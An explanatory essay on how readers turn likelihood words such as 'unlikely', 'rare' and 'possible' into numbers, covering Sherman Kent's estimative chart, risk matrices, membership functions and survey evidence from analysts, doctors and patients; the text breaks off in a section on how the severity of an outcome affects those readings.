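# What numbers people attach to likelihood words such as "unlikely" and "rare", and whether numeric ranges fix the problem in AI risk ratings

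## From a likelihood word to a number

A likelihood word is a word or phrase, such as "unlikely", "rare" or "almost certain", that states how probable something is. Psychologists call it a verbal probability. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists, doctors and people who assess the risks of AI systems all use likelihood words, partly because they feel more natural than percentages and partly because a percentage can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. But readers interpret the same word as different probabilities. Many organisations have therefore issued a standard vocabulary, an official list of likelihood words with the numeric range each should convey. How much such a list can help depends on where the misunderstanding starts and, for a risk with no track record, on whether the assessor had a defensible number in mind at all.

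### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

The classic case is a National Intelligence Estimate from March 1951, the twenty-ninth in a series that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wrote to give senior officials the agreed judgment of all the US intelligence services. It assessed the chance of an invasion that year of Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow. The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing paper from the same spring, reproduces the conclusion. The analysts could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack, but they judged from the military and propaganda preparations of its satellite states that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". They expected the satellite armies to carry it out, with "unofficial" Soviet help.

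A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the office, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he gave his own estimate as about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had worked on the text and agreed to it, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

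The story is usually told as proof that people attach different numbers to the same words, but it may also reflect disagreement about the chance of an attack. Kent asked what odds his colleagues had in mind, so their answers mix the meaning of the phrase with their views of Soviet intentions. Board members with different views could all agree to a phrase loose enough to cover them. An informal poll about one sentence cannot separate these explanations.

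By May 1951 the Satellites had become more capable of attacking with little or no warning, and the intelligence services reviewed the estimate. In the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), they repeated "serious possibility" and wrote that recent developments gave the conclusion "added emphasis". Readers also could not tell from this wording whether the analysts' odds had risen by ten points or not at all.

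Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, tried to fix this with a chart. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but gave that up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and the words could not have conveyed them. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five bands between impossibility and certainty.

| Kent's phrase | Central value | Give or take | Resulting range |
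|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 | 87 to 99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 | 63 to 87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 | 40 to 60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 | 20 to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 | 2 to 12% |

Kent kept "possible" off the scale. He wanted analysts to use it only for things that were neither certain nor impossible and to which they couldn't assign odds, and he forbade putting an adjective in front of it. "Serious possibility" broke these rules by adding an adjective that suggested odds.

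Kent's chart has gaps between its bands, so a 15% chance, for instance, has no phrase. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) note such gaps and add that Kent did no systematic research on how analysts or their readers understood the terms. Kent himself saw that a 30% chance of something grave is an important finding, but that an analyst who follows the chart and writes "improbable" will leave the reader with a more negative impression than the number warrants.

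Some senior people at the CIA never looked at the proposal, and many who did laughed at it. Kent called the opponents who gave reasons "poets" and people like himself "mathematicians". The poets thought he was giving language a false precision, and they wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for judgments that no evidence could make more precise. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) reports that R. Jack Smith, one of Kent's chief deputies, complained that the odds were turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet.

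Kent could not answer one of the poets' arguments, that many readers are poets too and miss exact meanings because they read for the general drift. He granted this ("I deplore it") and dropped the idea of printing the chart in every estimate. The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Photo-interpreters had their own strict definitions, in which "possible" meant roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" meant roughly what he called "almost certain". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, later printed the chart inside the cover of its estimates. By about 1982, though, a senior estimates officer had the impression that the poets had prevailed again.

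### From the assessor's belief to a decision

As in Kent's episode, an assessor forms a belief about how probable an event is and chooses a word for it, which a reader turns into a number, often without noticing. In most organisations, someone also enters the risk in a table that managers use to decide what to do. The assessor may misjudge the probability or choose a word that fits the belief badly, and the reader may interpret the word differently. A standard vocabulary addresses how people choose and interpret words, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief.

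The table at the end of this chain is usually a risk matrix, which ranks risks by crossing likelihood categories with severity categories. Each likelihood category bears a likelihood word as its name. If the organisation also tells its users what numeric range the name stands for, the category is an anchored one. A small matrix might look like this:

| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
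| Likely (over 60%) | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (20 to 60%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely (under 20%) | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose an engineer at a port thinks there is a 30% chance that a storm will close the harbour for a week in the coming year, which would do serious harm. She describes this in her report as "unlikely", a normal way to describe a 30% chance. A colleague who compiles the matrix copies the risk into the "unlikely" row, where it is rated low. But 30% belongs one row up, where the risk would be rated medium. If the port spends money only on risks rated medium or above, it will spend nothing on the storm. Nobody could detect the mistake without the printed ranges, because the word in the report matches the word in the table.

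### Likelihood, confidence and frequency

People confuse two other ideas with likelihood. One is confidence, meaning how good the evidence behind a judgment is. A person might give a 50% chance both to a well-tested coin landing heads and to the plaintiff winning an unfamiliar lawsuit. The likelihoods are equal, but an hour reading the case file could change the lawsuit estimate a lot, while further study won't change the coin estimate.

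The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence services, separates likelihood from confidence in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). Likelihood refers to an event or development, confidence refers to the basis for the judgment, and analysts may not put a degree of likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The rule did not end the confusion. Writers at National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, pointed out in 2019 that the same factors feed both measures. They gave a made-up example that they called nonsensical, in which one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow and the analysts have low confidence in this. Someone with poor evidence has little reason to be almost certain. An assessor who calls an event "remote" on thin evidence can make the same mistake at the low end of the scale.

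Readers seem to find ratings of likelihood more useful than ratings of confidence. In a trial that began in January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency printed percentages for the probability of its judgments and the letters A, B or C for its confidence in the sources. It then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Marchio reports that a majority liked the percentages and hardly anyone liked the letters, which the agency dropped. Because only about one in six replied, the survey probably over-represents people with strong views.

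The search for Osama bin Laden shows the confusion that can result when advisers don't separate likelihood from confidence. In spring 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him figures between about 30% and 95% for the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama reportedly complained of "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that for choosing between courses of action such a spread always reduces to one number. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible, the probability to act on is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. They grant that many people resist this step, since most of us prefer to bet on known odds, but hold that any other figure gives one of the two opinions more weight than the decision-maker believes it deserves. In their account, confidence should be used to show how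 far the estimate might shift with more information, and so whether waiting is worthwhile.

Probability also differs from frequency. When the CIA's Michael Morell put the chance that Bin Laden lived in the compound at 60%, he was reporting a degree of belief, because nobody could count how often Bin Laden lived there in a hundred similar cases. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a standard way to measure such a belief. A person chooses between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if a certain foreign leader falls from power by the end of the year, and the second wins if a marble drawn from an urn with 30 red marbles out of 100 is red. Someone who prefers the urn thinks the leader's fall is at most 30% probable. The questioner then changes the number of red marbles until the person has no preference between the bets. The share of red marbles at that point is the person's probability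 that the leader will fall.

"Rare" often describes frequency. A rare side effect is one that few patients suffer, and a doctor can count them. The count gives a base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen. A base rate becomes the probability of a single event only once someone specifies the period and the conditions. If a flood strikes on average once in ten years, independently from year to year, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, in the coming year and 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, over the coming decade. "Rare" and "more likely than not" can therefore both describe flooding on the same river, and a likelihood category without a stated period leaves the reader to guess which period the assessor meant.

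### Measuring what a word means to a reader

The easiest way to measure what a likelihood word means is to ask people for the single number that best represents it. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) did this for 18 expressions. It also asked people which range of numbers suited each expression, and which expressions suited each multiple of 5% from 5 to 95. The methods gave highly consistent results. But a single best estimate doesn't show how vague a word is. Two people might both answer 20% for "unlikely", even though one would accept the word for a 35% chance and the other would object to it at 25%.

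Many researchers therefore ask for a lower bound, a best estimate and an upper bound. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 members of the public for these numbers after showing them sentences from US intelligence reports. They asked what the report's writers meant by the likelihood word in each sentence. In a separate part of the study, they showed the words alone and asked what each meant "to you". The first question requires a guess at someone else's intention, so a reader who suspects the writers of caution or exaggeration may well answer the two questions differently.

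Three numbers still don't show how well the word fits each probability between the bounds. A membership function, which does show this, is a curve that gives each probability a value from 0, where the word does not fit at all, to 1, where it fits completely. For example, "unlikely" can fit 12% somewhat and 20% completely.

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, tested whether such curves describe anything real. They showed people pairs of probabilities as areas on spinners, like those in a board game, and asked how much better a given word described one than the other. From these comparisons they computed a curve for each person and word. They then gave people one probability and asked which of two words described it better, and the curves predicted the answers satisfactorily. The curves differed a great deal between people but were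 stable within each person, so careless answering does not fully explain the differences between readers. The researchers limited their conclusion to the setting of the experiment, where spinners displayed exact probabilities, unlike any forecast of a war or an accident.

Pair comparisons take time, and how fuzzy a word appears might depend on how researchers ask about it. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox therefore compared pair comparisons with direct ratings in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (1987). Ho and colleagues later used direct ratings with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts. Each analyst rated how well every multiple of 10% from 0% to 100% could stand in for a phrase, and the researchers drew lines through the 11 ratings to trace the curve.

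With only three answers per person, the usual shortcut is a triangle. Ho and colleagues set membership to 0 at the lower bound L, to 1 at the best estimate B and back to 0 at the upper bound U, and joined the points with straight lines. For a probability p:

- membership = 0 if p is at or below L;
- membership = (p − L) / (B − L) if p lies between L and B;
- membership = (U − p) / (U − B) if p lies between B and U;
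- membership = 0 if p is at or above U.

If a reader answers 10%, 20% and 40% for "unlikely", membership rises as (p − 10) / 10 from 10% to 20% and falls as (40 − p) / 20 from 20% to 40%, where p is the probability in percent. Probabilities of 15% and 30% both have a membership of 0.5. The triangle is lopsided because this reader's range extends further above 20% than below it.

Now let the same reader answer 0, 5 and 20 for "very unlikely". That curve reaches 1 at 5% and then falls as (20 − p) / 15. The two triangles cross where the falling side of "very unlikely" meets the rising side of "unlikely":

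(20 − p) / 15 = (p − 10) / 10

Multiplying out gives 200 − 10p = 15p − 150, so p = 14, where both words have a membership of 0.4. For this reader, "very unlikely" is the better description of chances below 14%, and "unlikely" is better above that. The same calculation on curves averaged over many people gives the boundaries between words for a whole vocabulary.

The triangle is used for convenience, and it treats the endpoints oddly. This reader named 10% as the lowest value "unlikely" could have, yet the formula gives 10% a membership of 0, as if the word did not fit it at all. Averaging readers' curves also loses information. Suppose a second reader answers 20, 35 and 50 for "unlikely". Each reader has a number that fits the word perfectly, but the average of their two curves peaks at only 0.625, at 35%. A low, wide group curve can therefore come from people who each find the word vague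 or from people who each use it precisely but disagree. Telling these apart requires the individual curves.

### Measuring agreement with an official range

Once an organisation has fixed a range for a word, researchers can check how closely readers follow it. Most studies use one of two scores, both of which compare the reader's interpretation of the word with the official range. Neither score measures the forecast's accuracy, so a reader can score perfectly even when the forecast is badly wrong.

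The consistency rate is the share of readers whose best estimate falls inside the official range. The official US intelligence range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20%, so if 30 of 100 readers give a best estimate in that range, the rate is 30%. The rate is easy to understand, but it depends on how wide the range is. The same US list defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45% and "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55%, so readers who answered at random would score better on "unlikely". The rate also doesn't measure how far an estimate falls outside the range. For "very unlikely", a best estimate of 21% counts as a miss just as 90% does.

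Percentage overlap uses the reader's lower and upper bounds instead. Wintle and colleagues divide the part that the reader's range shares with the official range by the total span of the two. They work through a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, against the official 5 to 20%:

- total span = 20 − 1 = 19 points;
- shared part = 15 − 5 = 10 points;
- percentage overlap = 10 / 19 = 52.6%.

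If the ranges do not meet, the score is negative, and it falls further below zero as the gap between them widens. If a reader answers 25 to 40%, the gap is 5 points and the total span is 35, so the score is −5/35, or −14.3%.

This score penalises larger misses more heavily, but it also penalises precise answers. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 10 to 12% has understood it as intended, but scores 2 / 15, or 13.3%. One who answers 0 to 100% has learned nothing from the word, but scores slightly higher, at 15%. The two scores can also give different results for the same reader. The reader with the range of 1 to 15% gets an overlap of 52.6% whatever their best estimate. Under the other score, that reader counts as consistent with a best estimate of 8% and as inconsistent with one of 4%.

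## How much people's readings differ

When a likelihood word has no official range, no reading of it is right or wrong, so researchers can only compare people's readings with one another. They have done this since the 1960s with intelligence analysts, soldiers, doctors, patients and students. Some concluded that people broadly agree on what many of the words mean, and others that the words are close to useless. They reached different conclusions partly because they measured agreement differently.

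### Intelligence analysts

In the year of Kent's essay, David Wark (1964), in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a much larger poll than Kent's. The respondents were 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. They read a list of 41 expressions, with no sentences around them, and gave each a chance out of 100 by marking 0, 10, 20 and so on. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. Sixteen expressions passed. These are some of the analysts' results:

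| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Some slight chance | 10% | 77% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Three of the eleven options lie within 10 points of 50%, so random marking would have produced about 27% agreement on "possibly". The analysts agreed more than that, but one of Wark's rules made their agreement look higher than it was. When someone marked several numbers, Wark recorded the average, so an analyst who thought "possibly" could mean anything from 10 to 90% was counted as answering 50%.

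Wark's analysts had no invasion to disagree about when they put a number on "serious possibility", yet their answers formed two peaks and ranged from about 25 to 95%. Kent's colleagues could therefore have given odds as far apart as 20 and 80% even if they all agreed about Soviet intentions. The policy officers usually gave lower numbers than the analysts, for example 80% against 90% for "highly likely". But their most common answer for "serious possibility" was 70%, higher than the analysts' 60%, whereas the policy chairman in Kent's episode had taken the phrase to mean a lower number than Kent did.

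Only one of the 303 respondents sided with Kent's "poets" and said that no number suited any of the expressions. Wark suspected, however, that many people who disliked the idea of assigning numbers had not replied.

NATO intelligence analysts later tested 23 military officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that differed only in the likelihood word and wrote down the percentage they took each to mean. Richards Heuer's *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* (1999), a chapter of a CIA book on how analysts think, plots every answer as a dot. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on the other phrases. *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) credits this test to Kent, but his own poll concerned a single phrase. With 23 people, one or two unusual readers can make a word look very vague,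 so the plot is better evidence that readings differ than of how much they differ.

Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, asked people to put probabilities into words rather than words into numbers. She showed 26 analysts from one UK intelligence organisation 11 circles, each with a pointer that could spin. The black share of the circles rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and the analysts described in words the chance that the pointer would stop on black. Because everyone could see the probability, differences of opinion about the event could not affect the wording.

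The 26 analysts used 145 different phrases. "Likely" covered chances from 60% to 80%, "unlikely" from 10% to 40%, and "possible" from 10% to 60%. These ranges reflect both analysts who used one phrase for several circles and analysts who used the same phrase as each other for different circles. Dhami also describes a 2008 study for the CIA in which 119 US analysts used 170 phrases. Each analyst was fairly consistent, and most of the variety came from differences between analysts.

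### Patients, doctors and students

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine, where patients have to interpret leaflets that call a side effect "rare". Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, gathered the average numbers people attached to 52 expressions in 20 studies, mostly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The data on science writers came from Mosteller and Youtz's own survey, which 238 of 637 people answered, and they released it in 1994 as *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions*. The studies differed in their questions, instructions and contexts, but for most expressions the averages differed only modestly. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages were consistent enough to base a standard vocabulary on.

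An average can be steady while the people behind it disagree. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed studies of people without medical training and report both. They found 24 studies, covering 145 terms, in which such people put numbers on likelihood words. For the terms with enough data, they pooled the averages and recorded how far the studies and the individuals ranged:

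| Word | Pooled average | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7 to 21% | 0 to 80% |
| Uncommon | 18% | 13 to 23% | 0 to 90% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13 to 27% | 0 to 85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37 to 62% | not reported |
| Common | 59% | 34 to 71% | 10 to 100% |
| Probable | 70% | 66 to 74% | 20 to 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66 to 94% | not reported |
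| Very likely | 84% | 75 to 93% | 20 to 100% |

Andreadis and colleagues conclude that, based on these studies, doctors can't be sure patients will take a "common" outcome to be more probable than a "rare" one. The last column looks alarming because it shows only the most extreme answers, which only four studies reported. One person misreading the question is enough to stretch the range for "rare" to 80%, and such ranges tend to widen as more people answer.

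The middle half of the answers is much narrower than the full range and a better guide to ordinary readers. In *Perception of Probability Words*, a University of Illinois survey, the middle half ran from 65 to 75% for "likely" and from 5 to 10% for "highly unlikely". *Words and numbers* (2024) surveyed 129 medical students and 68 journalism students, who answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The middle half of the medical students put "unlikely" at 1 to 2 and "likely" at 7 to 8. The journalism students agreed nearly as closely on those two words, but the middle half of their answers for "probably" ran from 5 to 8, compared with 7 to 8 for the medical students. Most readers of a word like "likely" are therefore within about ten points of each other, but a minority read it quite differently, and a warning sent to thousands of people will reach some of them.

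The conclusion of a survey of physicians sounds far more pessimistic. In *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted*, Ott (2021) asked 131 US-trained doctors to give a percentage or a range for each of 27 words. The most common answer for "unlikely" was 10%, but 77% of the doctors answered differently. A large majority agreed on a figure only for "average", "impossible" and "never". Ott concludes that doctors misunderstand such words more than 90% of the time.

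That conclusion depends on a very strict test, in which a doctor who answers 70% counts as disagreeing with one who answers 75%. For "probably", the most common answer was 75% among both Ott's doctors and Wark's intelligence analysts, yet Wark found 90% agreement by allowing 10 points either way, while Ott allowed no leeway and found 17%. The two groups may well have read the word in much the same way. Ott's standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from the average, are more informative. For "possible", the average was 35% and the standard deviation was 23 points, so an answer of 12% or 58% was quite ordinary.

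### Agreement on the order of words

People agree much more on which of two words means a higher likelihood than on what number either word stands for. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett, Mosteller and colleagues (1986) had physicians, medical students and other professionals rate 12 expressions, and the three groups' median answers were almost the same. When Kong and colleagues compared seven of the expressions with an earlier study, they found the same order but different numbers.

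Dhami and Wallsten (2005), in *Interpersonal Comparison of Subjective Probabilities*, found that participants had very different vocabularies for likelihood, but phrases that held the same rank in two people's lists had similar meanings. For example, if one person's second-weakest phrase was "doubtful" and another's was "slim chance", both would stand for roughly the same probability.

If one assessor rates every risk in a register, a shared order is enough for a manager to tell which risks the assessor thinks are more probable. But once two people's ratings go into the same list, the same risk can appear at two different levels even if both people agree on the order. Suppose one assessor uses "rare" for 1%, "unlikely" for 10% and "possible" for 30%, while a colleague uses the same words for 10%, 30% and 50%. The first assessor would rate a 30% risk "possible" and the colleague would rate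 it "unlikely".

Group averages are nearly as consistent as the order in which people rank the words, at least for the common words above 50%. O'Brien (1989), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 56 general practitioners to rate the likelihood conveyed by 23 phrases describing the chance that a medicine would cause a headache. Individual doctors' ratings varied a good deal, but several of the medians were identical to those from other medical groups. Ott compares his own figures with those from O'Brien and two other studies, and "probable" falls between 70 and 77% in all four.

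Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule for modifiers. "Very" halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale. The pooled average for "likely" is 72%, or 28 points below 100, so "very likely" should be 14 points below, at 86%. The figure in the review by Andreadis and colleagues is 84%. The rule places a negative the same halved distance above 0, so "unlikely" should be at 14%, compared with 18% in the review. The rule works less well for "very common". The average for "common" is 59%, so "very common" should be at 79%, but its pooled average in the three studies that tested it is only 60%.

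### The two meanings of "possible"

Mosteller and Youtz single out "possible" as an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Taken literally, it covers anything that isn't impossible, including an event with a 1% chance. In everyday speech it often suggests a moderate chance, perhaps close to even, as when someone says that a colleague will "possibly" come to dinner.

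These two readings would explain why the surveys agree so poorly on the word. The pooled average in the health studies is 43%. Ott's doctors averaged 35%, but their most common answer was 50%, and Dhami's analysts used the word for six of her eleven circles. If some readers have a few per cent in mind and others about 50%, hardly any of them mean 35 or 43%, and collecting more data would make the average more exact but no more useful.

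"Possibility" remains ambiguous even with an adjective. Adding "serious" may move a reader who takes the word literally from 1% to 30%, and one who takes it in its everyday sense from 50% to 70%, which still leaves them far apart. That would fit the two peaks in Wark's results for "serious possibility", although Wark did not ask people how they arrived at their answers. The ambiguity matters in risk work because many risk matrices call a middle category "possible", and an assessor who takes the word literally can place almost any risk there.

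### Negative words are not mirror images

People place "unlikely" further from the middle of the scale than "likely". In the pooled health studies, "likely" averages 22 points above the middle and "unlikely" 32 points below it, so the two averages add up to 90%, not the 100% expected if the words were mirror images. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* reports the same pattern for other pairs, except phrases built on the word "chance". *Ratings of Orally Presented Verbal Expressions of Probability by a Heterogeneous Sample* extends the finding from students to a broader public. In interviews with 966 Australian adults about 60 expressions, the positive member of a pair was again rated nearer the middle than the negative one. When people heard several expressions as an ordered sequence, the pairs were more symmetrical and the answers varied less.

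Positive and negative wording therefore lead readers to different numbers. If an engineer writes that a flood pump is "likely to work", the pooled average of 72% leaves a 28% chance of failure. If she writes that it is "unlikely to fail", the average reader will put the chance of failure at 18%, even though she may consider the two sentences equivalent.

Dhami adds that people read negative words less precisely than positive ones, citing a 2012 study by Smithson and colleagues, and recommends that official lists avoid negative words. The surveys described here only weakly support the claim about precision, and any loss is small when measured in percentage points. Dhami's analysts spread "unlikely" over four of the circles and "likely" over three. In Wark's poll, 90% of the analysts agreed on "probably" and 85% on "probably not", while 83% agreed on "likely" and 80% on "unlikely". Among the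 medical students, the middle half of the answers was equally narrow for both words.

### People expect more agreement than there is

Readers would cope better with vague words if they knew how much others' readings differed, but doctors and auditors underestimated the differences in two studies. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal Probabilities: Ambiguous, Context-Dependent, or Both?*, asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range wide enough to contain 90% of other doctors' readings. On average, the ranges contained less than 65%. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994) asked auditors the same question about 23 phrases, and the auditors' ranges contained only 56% of the actual answers.

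The doctors may have been overconfident about ranges in general, not just about the meanings of words. Heuer's chapter explains that people who give a range for an unknown quantity, such as another country's missile production, also tend to make it too narrow. Whatever the cause, people who rely on a written judgment and assume that they share its meaning see no reason to ask about it.

Heuer describes an analyst who wrote in an article that a cease-fire "is holding but could be broken within a week". When asked for a number, the analyst said he had meant about 30%. A second analyst, who had helped write the article, put the chance at about 80%, though both had believed they agreed. As with Kent's colleagues, part of the gap may have been a real difference of opinion about the cease-fire.

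Vague words can also hide agreement. Heuer argued for months with a colleague about whether an important source was genuine. Heuer thought the source probably was, and the colleague thought the source was probably under hostile control. When Heuer finally asked for a number, the colleague put the chance of hostile control at "at least" 51%. Heuer gave the same figure for the source being genuine. Both were close to undecided, and the argument ended.

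### Small probabilities and large ratios

Most of these studies measure disagreement in percentage points, which understates it for low probabilities. Chances of 1% and 10% are nine points apart, and so are chances of 61% and 70%. If a factory fire would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $6.1 million at 61% and $7 million at 70%, a difference of about 15%. At 1% the expected loss is $100,000, and at 10% it is $1 million, which is ten times as much. A $300,000 sprinkler system that would prevent the loss is worth buying if the chance of a fire is 10%, but not if it is 1%.

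The words that seem clearest are often the vaguest when the spread of answers is measured as a ratio. In the Illinois survey, the middle half of the answers for "almost no chance" ran from 1 to 5%, a fivefold difference. For "likely" it ran from 65 to 75%, which is a wider range in percentage points but a ratio of only about 1.15. Ott's comparison of four medical studies shows the same pattern in averages. The average for "unlikely" varies from 10 to 20% between the studies, a factor of two, while the average for "probable" varies by a tenth. The pooled averages for "rare" look steady on a 100-point scale, but they differ by a factor of three between the lowest study and the highest.

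Wark's test can count readings as a consensus even when they would lead to different decisions. "Some slight chance" reached a consensus because 77% of the analysts answered 0, 10 or 20%. An official who reads the phrase as 20% has good reason to prepare for the event, but one who reads it as 0% has none. Heuer describes an ambassador in Cairo who learns that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the embassy. If the ambassador already thinks the chance is at most one in a hundred, he may do very little. If he thinks it may be as high as one in four, he may do quite a lot. The phrase fits both beliefs, so in either case he will find that the report confirms what he believed.

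Risk assessors spend much of their time at this end of the scale. Most organisations would notice a disaster with a 70% chance of happening without a formal assessment, but they need one for severe events that will probably not happen. For these events, the difference between a one in ten chance and a one in a thousand chance largely decides how much protection is worth buying.

### What the answer scale adds

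The way researchers ask may account for some of the spread and some of the high averages. Wark's respondents had no option between 0 and 10%, so an analyst who thought a word meant one in a thousand had to choose either 0 or a number a hundred times too high. In Dhami's study, the lowest circle above zero was 10% black, so the study could not show which words, if any, analysts use for a 1% chance.

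Letting people choose any number helps less than one might expect, because they round. In Ott's survey 78% of the answers ended in 0 or 5, and in the Illinois survey almost 86% did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the smallest such number above zero is 5%. Respondents can write 0.1%, but the scale encourages whole numbers, and someone who only wants to convey "very small" has little reason to use a decimal. Mosteller and Youtz also note that the choice of scale affects answers about extreme values.

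Averaging raises the result further. If nine people take "rare" to mean 1% and the tenth takes it to mean 80%, the average is 8.9%, close to the pooled figure of 10% in the health studies, even though the median is 1% and nobody chose a number near 9%. No answer can fall below 0% to offset the 80%, so a few high readings have a large effect on the average for any word near the bottom of the scale. The pooled figure is good evidence that some people read "rare" as a substantial chance, but weaker evidence of how the typical reader understands it.

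Andreadis and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Graham and colleagues but left it out of their averages. It used a very different scale, which ran only from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000. On this scale, 262 women attending check-ups for breast cancer matched words with chances of treatment complications. For "rare", 58% chose 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of the 10% average from the other studies.

Graham's options pushed the answers down, so the result doesn't prove that "rare" means 1 in 10,000. The women could not choose anything above 1%, and 1 in 10,000 was also their most common answer for "very rare", which suggests that some would have gone lower if the list had allowed it. A scale from 0 to 100, by contrast, tends to push answers up. Such effects might move an average by a few points for words near the middle of the scale, but for "rare" the choice of scale can change the answer by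 more than all the differences between the groups in the other studies.

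## Why the same word means different numbers in different sentences

Surveys that present likelihood words in a bare list probably understate how much readers differ. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes two studies, one with political forecasters and one with students, in which people's numbers for most expressions varied more when the word appeared in a sentence than when it appeared alone. A sentence names an event, and readers already have opinions about how common it is, how bad it would be and why someone is telling them about it. These opinions can also lead one reader to give the same word different numbers in different sentences.

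### How common the event is

The US National Weather Service allowed its forecasters to use "slight chance" of rain only for a probability of 10 or 20%, "chance" for 30 to 50%, and "likely" for 60 or 70%. Because they used these definitions every day, the forecasters are a good group for testing whether a word can keep one meaning.

Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, gave professional weather forecasters sentences about medicine. When told there was a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained and not broken, the forecasters put the probability at 39% on average. For a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot, they put it at 18%. The official range for "chance" includes 39%, but 18% falls in the range for "slight chance".

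Wallsten and Budescu conclude that "meanings cannot be legislated". That goes further than the evidence, because nobody had told the forecasters to apply their rain definitions to ankles and vaccines. The result does suggest that people won't automatically apply a definition they use every day in one field to another. The two sentences also differ in severity as well as base rate, since a deadly reaction to a vaccine is much worse than a sprain and much rarer.

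A second experiment dealt with this problem by having students read forecasts on the same subject that differed only in the event's base rate (how probable a separate group judged it to be beforehand). People give "probable" a higher number when it describes snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. The base rate strongly affected the numbers for middling words such as "possible" and higher ones such as "usually", but had much less effect on low words such as "rarely".

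This is only partly reassuring for people who assess rare disasters. The numbers people attach to low-probability words have little room to move, but when a probability is small, a fall of even a few points matters a great deal. In experiments by Tsao and Wallsten, people also read low and medium phrases differently depending on whether there were two or four possible outcomes.

The students' numbers looked like some kind of average of the word's usual meaning and the base rate. Suppose a reader takes "possible" on its own to mean 40% and gives the word and the base rate equal weight. If the event normally happens 60% of the time, the reader estimates (40 + 60) / 2 = 50%. If it normally happens 10% of the time, the estimate is 25%. A competent forecaster has already allowed for the base rate, so a reader who averages it in counts it twice.

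The adjustment could still be sensible if forecasters also consider how common an event usually is when they choose their words. A forecaster who calls October snow "probable" may mean only that it is much more likely than usual for October. In that case, a reader who lowers the number will be closer to what the forecaster believes. The experiments measured only how readers interpret the words, so they don't show how often forecasters use them this way.

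Numbers reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numeric forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the events seemed on scales without numbers. The ratings still varied with the context. This could happen even when the base rates people stated didn't differ, if an event seemed typical of its setting, as malaria might seem typical of a tropical city.

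### How bad the outcome is

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked whether the severity of an event also affects the number people attach to a word. In one experiment, people imagined that their doctor had used a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. On average, they gave higher numbers for more serious conditions.

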